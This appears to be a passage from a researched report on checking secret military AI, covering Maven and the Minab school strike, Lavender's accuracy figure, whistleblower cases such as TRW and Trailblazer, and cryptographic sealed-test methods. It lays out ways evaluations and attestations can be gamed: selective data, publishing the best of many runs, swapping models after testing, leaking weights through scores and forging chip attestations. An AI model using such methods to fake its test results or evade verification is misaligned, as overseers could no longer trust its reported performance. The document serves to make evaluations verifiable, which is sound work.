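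According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. The disagreement suggests that some users relied on a check that the vendor did not think it had promised. To test whether the software can flag outdated intelligence, an agency could take several hundred sites whose use has changed, load the old records along with recent images, and count how many sites the system flags.

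*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) has a headline that goes further than the evidence. The article says investigators found several causes, including old images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. No public document shows whether a model first proposed the school or Maven merely displayed an entry from an old target list. It is also unclear who reviewed the entry, and whether planners would have attacked the school without Maven. They might well have, since the faulty record was years old, but a slower process might have given someone time to find the analyst's note.

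The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before November 3, though the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months. It was still unpublished in late October.

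Even a full account of Minab would cover only one strike, so it would not give Maven's error rate. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

### Finding out which strikes used AI

Details about a strike sometimes become public years later. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven worked as designed by detecting a real vehicle, but the vehicle was wrongly treated as an enemy one. A test that scored Maven on finding vehicles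 would have counted this detection as a success.

In another case, the military contradicted itself about whether AI was involved. American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of February 2, 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among those Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm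 assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

If the spokesperson was right, the military could not compare AI-assisted strikes with others even internally. Outsiders are also losing some official data on results. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

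The Pentagon could help outsiders most by publishing, after a delay, the date and rough location of each strike and what AI did in it. Each entry should state whether software first proposed the target, only helped to check it, or only displayed it. Recording only whether AI was used would be of little use in a war like the one in Iran, where the answer would be yes for almost every strike. Airwars and others could then match the list to their casualty records.

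The Pentagon could also publish its own findings on civilian harm for each of those groups, along with the type of target and the rules in force, since commanders may use AI on easier or harder targets. If 14 percent of strikes harmed civilians in one group and 20 percent did in another, researchers would need about 600 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Somalia had 217 strikes in the four years that Shabibi compared, so researchers would have to combine several campaigns.

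## Whistleblowers, leaks and lawsuits

People who work on a secret system may know things that outsiders can't see, such as failed trials, tests that a company left out of its report, discarded data, and warnings that managers ignored. But an insider usually sees only part of a program, and may have lost a job over it or stand to win money from a lawsuit. Taking classified papers home is a crime, so insiders often leave behind the documents that would prove their story. Anyone checking the story should find out what the insider could see and when, and whether someone else wrote down the same facts at the time.

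### Nira Schwartz and the missile defense software

In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing an interceptor to destroy nuclear warheads in space. An enemy missile might release balloons and other decoys along with its warhead, so the interceptor had to identify the warhead. The company TRW wrote software that compared each object's infrared signal with the signals expected from warheads and decoys, then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

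TRW hired Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer, in September 1995. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), she helped evaluate a planned addition to the software. In February 1996 she told TRW that the addition had failed to extract the features needed to identify objects, and demanded that the company inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of any money recovered.

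Schwartz later added allegations about a flight test in June 1997. She had left more than a year earlier, so she could not have witnessed it as an employee. TRW said in the Fox News article *GAO* that she had also lacked the clearance for critical data on the project.

In that test, a sensor built by Boeing observed a mock warhead and several decoys in space. TRW reported that its software, run on the recorded signals, had ranked the mock warhead first. The contractors called the sensor's performance "excellent," although they disclosed in their report that it had not cooled properly and had often detected objects that weren't there. A Boeing engineer had tracked the objects by hand because the automatic tools weren't ready, but a real interceptor would have to track them without human help.

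In April 1998 the contractors disclosed in writing that TRW's result was based on about a third of the target signals. They had left out most of the early signals, recorded while the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, and some from the last seconds. Schwartz alleged that they dropped the last seconds because the software had picked a decoy during them. When the contractors analyzed a few of those seconds, a decoy rose in the ranking, but the mock warhead stayed first. GAO could not determine what the software would have picked in the remaining seconds.

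Discarding data can make a useless system look good. Suppose that software merely guesses among 10 objects, so that it picks the warhead 10 percent of the time. If an analyst can try five separate stretches of data and report the best one, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

TRW may have had good technical reasons for each exclusion, but a reader can rely on such reasons only if the analyst chose the exclusion rule before seeing the results.

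### The reviews of TRW's software

Nichols Research, a contractor that already advised the project office, ran the software on 48 simulated cases and found it met the requirements in 45. The simulated threats were simple, and Nichols gave the software exact descriptions of how the warhead and decoys would look. Nichols never ran it on the flight data, although it had the software and the raw signals. Its engineers said this would take two weeks once they had everything they needed.

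A Pentagon criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be fully objective, so the program office asked a standing advisory group, the Phase One Engineering Team, for a second review. Five scientists from three federally funded research centers did the review, according to MIT News. They reported in January 1999 that the software was well designed and that their own version of it produced essentially the same results as TRW's. But they used signals that Boeing and TRW had already selected and processed. They also warned that the software was unlikely to work well if real targets differed from those it was designed for.

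GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight test. The Justice Department had relied mainly on those two reviews when it declined in March 1999 to join Schwartz's lawsuit.

Representative Howard Berman and Senator Charles Grassley had asked GAO whether TRW or anyone else had falsified results. GAO instead examined whether the contractors had told the program office about the test's main results and limitations, and found that they had by April 1998. Walker (2003), the head of GAO, explained to Berman that the courts would judge the fraud allegation and that GAO had found no evidence of wrongdoing. The review's lead technical analyst later told Berman that the team had found such evidence and that GAO had withheld it. By then, Walker had ordered two examinations of the review, which concluded that it met auditing standards.

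The change of question matters because telling the program office about the discarded data is evidence against fraud, but doesn't show that the software could find a warhead. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that the Pentagon and the contractors considered GAO's findings irrelevant because the department had since chosen a different design.

In February 2003 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss Schwartz's case, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets. Congressman Howard Berman replied in his office's *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003) that GAO had published an unclassified report on the same test after a Pentagon review, so a court could hear at least some of the allegations. The judge dismissed the case that year without deciding whether TRW had misreported anything.

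Secrecy also delayed a check on the second review. Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had analyzed the Patriot videos, accused two panel members from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory of misconduct. MIT said it could not use the panel's report in an investigation because the report was classified. The Pentagon eventually appointed Brendan Godfrey, an Air Force research director, to investigate, and in 2007 he found the allegations unsubstantiated, according to MIT News. The Tech (2007), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Godfrey faulted Postol for relying on a version of the report with the secret parts blacked out. Godfrey had seen more of the evidence than Postol, but he worked for the department whose program the panel had supported.

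### Trailblazer and ThinThread

Around 2000 the NSA was struggling to find useful intelligence in fast-growing internet and telephone traffic. A small team inside the agency built a prototype called ThinThread to sort the traffic. The agency instead chose a much larger program, Trailblazer, which relied mostly on commercial technology and outside contractors. By common estimates Trailblazer cost more than $1 billion, and the NSA abandoned it in 2006.

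William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, who had worked on ThinThread before retiring from the NSA, complained to the Pentagon inspector general in 2002. Diane Roark, who had overseen the agency as a congressional staff member, joined them. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the NSA, helped the auditors. The complainants knew the technology well, but they might have overrated a system that some of them had built.

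Their complaint alleged that Trailblazer had wasted money, and that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent needs and altered or suppressed studies. The Department of Defense Inspector General's auditors finished their classified report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems*, in December 2004. The inspector general's office released a heavily redacted copy in 2016, two and a half years after a researcher requested it.

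The readable parts support the complaint about Trailblazer better than the case for ThinThread. In July 2001, an outside team working at the direction of the House Intelligence Committee found Trailblazer "poorly executed" and too expensive. The team had not built the rival system, and its finding predates the complaint.

The auditors summarized a test team's March 2002 assessment of ThinThread. The testers reported no technical issues that would have prevented a further step, which is redacted. But they found that ThinThread had no clear specifications and no method for validating its results, so nobody could determine whether it had succeeded. Some of its supporters have said it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. The readable parts of the audit don't support that claim or include a trial of both systems on the same data.

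The NSA's managers disputed the audit, saying it left out important information and included misleading statements. Many witnesses had asked the auditors not to identify them because they feared reprisals from management.

In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of Drake and all four complainants while looking for the source of a newspaper story about warrantless wiretapping. Prosecutors charged none of them with that leak. But Drake had spoken to a Baltimore Sun reporter about waste at the NSA, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with 10 felonies, including five under the Espionage Act, which carried up to 35 years in prison in total. In June 2011 prosecutors dropped all 10 charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to a year of probation and community service. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's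 office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped expose Drake to prosecutors.

### Lavender's 90 percent

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's (2024) investigation *Lavender*, for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, was based on interviews with six intelligence officers. According to +972 Magazine, all six had served in the current war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

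The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that the system had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists, which contained as many as 37,000 people. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* relays the officers' account that they typically spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

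The 90 percent figure measures precision, not recall. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 86 to 93 percent. Even if the later lists were as accurate as the sample, that range implies roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names among 37,000 people.

They may have been less accurate. The officers said the number of people marked depended on where commanders set the threshold, and lowering it would normally let in weaker matches. "Affiliated" was also loosely defined. One source said the developers' training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If a fifth of the people scored as correct had only civilian jobs, the share of fighters would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, and more than 10,000 of the 37,000 would not be fighters.

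The ground truth is uncertain too. If the checkers used the same phone records as Lavender, they partly measured whether people agreed with the machine. A strike could also miss a correctly identified target. The officers described attacks on family homes in which the intended target turned out not to be there.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But in a 2023 lecture, which The Guardian reported after the investigation came out, an Israeli intelligence officer described software that started from known Hamas members and ranked other people by their similarity to them. The lecture makes a system like Lavender considerably more believable, though it doesn't support the 90 percent figure.

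In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database from May of that year. It named about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. By those figures, about 17 percent of the dead were named militants. The army disputed the numbers. Even if they are right, they can't be used to calculate Lavender's precision, because many of the others died near a target or in strikes that had nothing to do with Lavender. The army has never published the sample behind the 90 percent accuracy figure.

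### Legal routes for a complaint

An American with a clearance can lawfully report secret problems only to people entitled to hear them, such as inspectors general and certain congressional committees. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes protected disclosures as those that expose possible fraud, waste and abuse. Reporting that a detector misses 60 percent of its targets doesn't clearly qualify, unless someone lied about it or wasted a great deal of money.

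A 1998 law for intelligence employees and contractors is better suited to challenging claims that a system works. It covers complaints about an "urgent concern," which includes a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity or a false statement to Congress about such an activity. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An analyst who knew that a director had given Congress a false accuracy figure could clearly use this law to report it.

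The law forbids reprisals, but a complainant who loses a security clearance usually loses their job too, and courts seldom review the merits of clearance decisions. In 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ended anonymous complaints and required investigators to update the accused person every 14 days. House Oversight Democrats (2025) warned that these updates could lead to retaliation and destruction of evidence. They also cited reports that military officials had to sign nondisclosure agreements about operations in Latin America. Such agreements cannot lawfully override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but they may deter people who don't know that.

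A reporter or researcher can request records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency may withhold classified facts and internal deliberations, as it did with the Trailblazer audit. It may also withhold a company's trade secrets, so a request for a vendor's secret test scores could fail on several grounds.

### The state secrets privilege

The privilege that ended Schwartz's lawsuit took its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 Supreme Court case about the crash of a military plane carrying secret equipment. Congressional Research Service (2011) sets out the test. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether the claim is justified, without forcing the government to reveal the secret. If the judge accepts the claim, the privilege holds no matter how much the evidence is needed.

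The widows in *Reynolds* wanted the Air Force's accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures, and the families argued that it contained no real secrets. Judges can ask to read such a document privately, but the Supreme Court upheld the government's secrecy claim without reading the report.

A successful secrecy claim doesn't always end a case, since the parties may have enough other evidence. Effectiveness is especially hard to try this way because the secret evidence is often the main evidence. In a 1991 ruling, Judge Winter upheld the dismissal of a suit against the makers of a ship's missile defenses, which had allegedly failed to stop an attack. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co.* (2005), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of another suit by Schwartz, against a different missile contractor, for similar reasons. In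 the Montgomery case, by contrast, the secrecy order left the disputed software open to inspection.

Leaks don't necessarily help a plaintiff. *The State Secrets Privilege*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that under a 2022 Supreme Court decision, information can remain privileged after appearing in public if the government has never confirmed or denied it. A court might therefore refuse to hear evidence about a system's secret error rate even after a newspaper has printed it.

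The Justice Department promised in 2009 to use the state secrets privilege narrowly. *Amicus Brief of Professor Laura K. Donohue* argues that courts have rarely found it appropriate to dismiss a case because of the privilege. That may be true of lawsuits in general, but it is little reassurance to someone whose case depends on a classified test.

### Laws for AI whistleblowers

Existing law protects employees of defense contractors who report gross waste or legal violations related to a contract, and separate rules cover intelligence work. Staff at AI companies have less protection when they report conduct that is dangerous but legal. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill some of that gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let foreigners obtain the technology,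 or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. Companies could not use employment agreements to waive those rights.

Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. An engineer who reported that a targeting model was dangerously inaccurate might qualify under the bill, but one who reported only that an intelligence tool was useless probably would not.

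California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced models when they report catastrophic risks. But it excludes risks from lawful activities of the federal government, so it is unlikely to help with most complaints about military AI.

### How far to believe an insider

An insider's account should change an outsider's mind to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the system fails than if it works. Suppose that half of all secret programs fail, and that insiders speak out about 10 percent of the failures and 3 percent of the successes. A complaint then raises the probability of failure from 50 percent to:

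0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.03) ≈ 77%

If nobody speaks out, the probability falls only to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.97), or about 48 percent. These rates are invented, but when people can lose their careers or their freedom for speaking out, silence is weak evidence that a program works.

A document from the time can add much stronger evidence. If an internal record of a failed test is nine times as likely to turn up when the system fails as when it works, finding one would raise the 77 percent to about 97 percent, assuming the record is independent of the complaint. Accounts that share a source are not independent, so six officers who heard the same figure at the same briefing provide only one measurement.

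By this standard, outsiders can be nearly certain that TRW's success claim rested on selected data, because the contractors disclosed it themselves. That removes much of the support for the claim, but is only modest evidence that the software didn't work. Outsiders should be confident that Trailblazer was in trouble and much less sure that ThinThread was better. The army probably produced the 90 percent figure for Lavender, since officers who criticized the system had little reason to invent such a flattering number, but the figure's accuracy depends on how the checkers decided who belonged to Hamas.

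## Technical proofs that a hidden test was run as stated

In the dispute over TRW's missile software, the company's claim of success turned out to rest on about a third of the target signals. Cryptography can make such selection much harder to hide. A vendor and an evaluator can fix the model, the test cases and the scoring rule before a test, keep all three secret, and still give outsiders a score they can check. Outsiders can then confirm that a particular model got that score on a particular set of test cases, but not that those cases resemble wartime conditions.

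### Commitments, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment is a published number that identifies a file without revealing it. To make one, a vendor runs its file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same number. If the vendor later shows the file to an inspector, the inspector can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published number to see whether the vendor has swapped the file.

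A fingerprint can reveal the contents of a file if they are easy to guess. If an agency committed to a file containing only a whole-number percentage score, anyone could fingerprint all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it.

An attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which program and data it ran. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The chip encrypts everything in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also signs a fingerprint of the software running there, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that the computer's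 owner and the chip's maker would have to collude to break these protections. That holds only if the hardware has no flaws and the software inside the enclave doesn't leak data.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for example that the model with a given fingerprint gives a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing anything else about the model's weights. A vendor can always prove a true statement but has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false one. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

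Enclaves have a large advantage for secret tests because they can hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the vendor. In the zero-knowledge systems described below, the vendor needs the questions to produce the proofs, so the evaluator can hide the questions from the public but not from the vendor.

### A sealed test of a launcher detector

The test below adds advance commitments to a protocol that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built.

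1. The vendor and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test. They publish its source code, so that anyone can rebuild it and calculate its fingerprint.
2. The vendor publishes a commitment to its weights and settings, including the threshold at which the detector raises an alert.
3. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the test images, the correct answers and the scoring rule. Neither side has sent the other anything yet, so neither can adapt its files to the other's.
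4. The secure hardware starts the program and creates a new encryption key. It signs a report containing the program's fingerprint, the public half of the key and a random number from each side, which shows that the report is fresh.
5. Each side checks the report, encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them in.
6. The program fingerprints the files and stops if they don't match the commitments.
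7. It runs the detector on every image and calculates the score, such as 45 of 50 launchers found and 3 false alarms among 3,000 other vehicles.
8. The hardware signs a statement that joins the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test set and the program. The statement goes into a public log, and the enclave erases its memory.

| Party | What it learns | How it could cheat | What would make cheating harder |
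|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The score and the approximate size of the test | Test many versions and publish the best score, or deploy a different model afterwards | Log every test when it starts, and check the model in use |
| Evaluator | The score and the approximate size of the model | Hide pieces of the weights in the score, or choose unfair cases | Publish few digits, and let a third party inspect the test set |
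| Computer's owner | The size and timing of encrypted traffic | Tamper with the chip, or halt a test that is going badly | Guard the machine, and log unfinished tests |
| Chip maker | Nothing, if honest | Certify a fake chip that reads both files and signs any score | Repeat the test on another maker's chips |
| Public | The score and the fingerprints | Takes no part | |

The evaluator's scoring code is a risk to the vendor because it handles the model's outputs and controls what leaves the enclave. A ten-digit score could carry about 33 bits of secret information, while a whole-number percentage can carry fewer than seven. That is tiny compared with a file of weights, but leaks add up across tests, so the vendor should still limit how many one evaluator can run.

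Repeated testing is probably the easiest way for a vendor to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that a leading AI lab tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Suppose that 27 versions of a detector all have a true accuracy of 84 percent and make independent errors on a test of 500 images. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

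The best of 27 such scores will be about two standard errors too high on average, so the vendor could publish roughly 87 percent without having improved anything. The hardware would correctly sign that score, and readers could discount it only if the log also listed the other 26 attempts.

### Experiments with enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three public benchmarks. They used Amazon's enclaves, which at the time ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run large models. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, while a GPU without an enclave handled 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor and leaves out the enclave.)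 In the enclave, a test with 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 15 hours and cost less than six dollars, so neither time nor cost would be much of an obstacle for a purchase worth millions.

Memory was a worse problem. To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers stored its weights less precisely. This smaller version answered 51.4 percent of questions on a general knowledge test correctly, against 58.9 percent for the more precise version on the GPU. The researchers' protocol can attest that the smaller model came from the larger one, but the two aren't equally accurate, so a vendor that deploys the larger model should have that one tested.

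Newer hardware removes much of this limit. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's protection now covers GPUs and encrypts the links between them, so a model can run across several chips.

The first trials with GPUs used harmless material. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tested the procedure with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this trial did not protect anyone's real secrets.

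In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test with real secrets. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, supplied prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve set that no model had processed. The model and prompts both went into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The paper gives no scores, and it cites a figure of less than 5 percent for the extra computing without measuring it. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so outsiders would still have to trust their grading.

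The researchers had planned for the risk that the vendor's own code would leak the prompts. The vendor may black out parts of its code, but software checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. Applying this check to all of Gemini's code proved too much work, so AVERI accepted the arrangement even though it could not inspect some of the code.

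Google owned the model, ran the data center and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, but a suspicious evaluator would still want someone other than Google to run at least the computer and the verification. The researchers call the reliance on Google's verification a weakness to fix. They also found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

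Who holds the computer matters because secure chips have flaws. In 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the protections of widely used chips, in some cases well enough to forge attestations. Chip makers generally say their products aren't designed to stop such attacks. If an agency runs the test in its own building, the vendor has to trust it not to extract the weights, and the public has to trust it not to forge the score. Guards from both sides would probably need to watch the machine.

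Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from different makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. This makes a forged score less likely to fool everyone. But it puts the weights and the test set at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose them.

### Experiments with zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem of faulty chips, and they have become much faster. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that could convert many kinds of model into a form suitable for proofs. For a simple image classifier with 19,800 parameters, proofs took 3.1 seconds per image, so a test on 1,000 images would take under an hour. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, a proof for one token took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte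 file. On one machine, 1,000 one-token answers would take about 32 days.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with university researchers and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from that model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions, each 1,024 tokens long with a one-token answer, would take about 2.6 hours. Maverick has more than a million times as many parameters as the model that would have taken 32 days, though it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

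| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 s for one token | 2.7 s | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion | 388 s for one run of the model | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | No |

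The systems ran on different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which used zkLLM as a baseline for a faster method.

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, which would be expensive for every response in a war but not for an occasional test. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. This suits multiple-choice questions better than long intelligence summaries. Solberg's own system proves every token of a reply and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the whole model, so the system is meant for models whose weights are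 already public.

Both systems prove the answers of a modified model, because proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic and AI companies normally run models with rounded decimals. Small differences in rounding can change which token comes next. Solberg's whole-number version of one model picked a different next token from the original at 13.7 percent of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two collections of text. Test scores can differ much less. Solberg found differences of at most 1.7 percentage points on two standard benchmarks for two other models. An agency that relies on such a proof should still either use the whole-number version in operations or measure how far the two versions differ on its own test.

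Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this problem by leaving the normal model alone and checking random pieces of its computation, within a margin for rounding. If a share s of the pieces is bad, checking k of them at random will catch at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10 percent of the pieces are bad, 30 random checks will catch the provider about 96 percent of the time. Song's standard is far stricter, because a provider could retry in secret until the checks missed the bad pieces. Song's default settings keep this standard practical by guaranteeing detection only when at least half of the computation is bad. They would catch a vendor who substituted a cheaper model for a whole response, but might miss one who tampered with a few answers.

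### Checking nuclear warheads without seeing inside

Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. Before a country gets credit for dismantling a warhead, an inspector wants to know that it is real, but detailed radiation measurements would reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement inside a sealed box and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. The warhead's owner has to worry that the box secretly stores the measurement, while the inspector has to worry that a hidden switch turns the light green. Vendors and evaluators have the same two worries about an enclave.

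In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret image. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, explains the idea using photographic film. The inspected country secretly exposes two films with the negative of the warhead's radiation image. The inspector places one film behind a reference warhead and the other behind the object being checked, then shines radiation through both objects. If an object matches the negative on its film, the two images cancel out and the film turns an even gray, which reveals nothing about the design.

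A country could try to pass off a fake warhead by preparing one film with the fake's negative. But the inspector decides at random which film goes behind which object, so half the time the fake's negative ends up behind the real warhead and a pattern appears. A cheat has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, and at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 10 rounds with newly prepared films.

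The 2014 work relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a laboratory demonstration with neutrons, detectors without electronics, and arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. A team at MIT demonstrated a different method on mock warheads in 2018.

No nuclear treaty is known to have used zero-knowledge checks. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors counted the covered objects on a missile and used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that would track warheads with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. It combines different hash functions so that neither country has to rely entirely on one that the other designed. Checks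 on AI tests need less physical equipment and no treaty, so they could spread faster, but the record with warheads suggests that it may be a long time after a working demonstration before any government is willing to use them.

The film method also depends on having a genuine reference object. It shows only that two objects match, so a fake will pass if the reference is a matching fake. Inspectors would have to get a genuine reference some other way, perhaps by choosing a warhead at random from a missile on active duty.

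### True scores on bad tests

An AI test has the same weakness. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." A sealed test can mislead even when nobody cheats and every fingerprint matches. If half of the vehicles in the test are launchers, the hardware may correctly sign a precision of 95 percent for a detector that would reach only 15 percent where launchers are rare.

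The agency could avoid this mistake by releasing recall and the false-alarm rate separately. Showing that the test images resemble those from the next war would be harder. A commitment prevents the agency from changing the test set later, but it doesn't prevent the set from being full of desert photographs, with no snow, netting or decoys.

Outsiders also cannot see errors in the test set's answer key. Suppose that analysts mislabeled 50 of 1,000 images. A perfect detector would score 95 percent, but one that had learned to repeat the analysts' mistakes would score 100 percent and rank above it in the signed results.

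Advance commitments help with these problems because they stop an agency from quietly changing the cases or the answers after seeing the results. They also let the agency show the test file years later to an inspector with a clearance, who can confirm that it is the original and judge how realistic it was. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a proof that a model was trained on a particular committed set of data, which could help show that the vendor didn't train on the test. The method covers a simpler kind of model than the neural networks used for images and language.

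### Linking the tested model to the one in use

A vendor could pass a sealed test with an excellent model and then deliver a cheaper one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that testing a model's behavior cannot verify that it is the expected version. A fingerprint of the weights can, if someone trustworthy takes it. In the last stage of the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that serves users takes a fingerprint of the weights as it loads them and stops if they differ from the tested ones. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a similar design in which an open-source server signs the fingerprint of a vendor's secret weights, and a certificate links that fingerprint to a benchmark score. The participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* judged it feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running.

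On a classified network, an agency could build the link as follows.

The first step would be to fingerprint everything that affects the output, including a detector's alert threshold. For a language model, the instructions it receives and the software that selects documents for it can matter as much as the weights. The test has to cover the same combination of components that the agency will use.

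The servers would then load only combinations on a list signed by the testers. Checking attestations normally involves the manufacturers' certificates and lists of compromised chips, which an offline network can't download. Staff would have to bring them in by hand and keep them up to date, or a chip known to be compromised would still pass.

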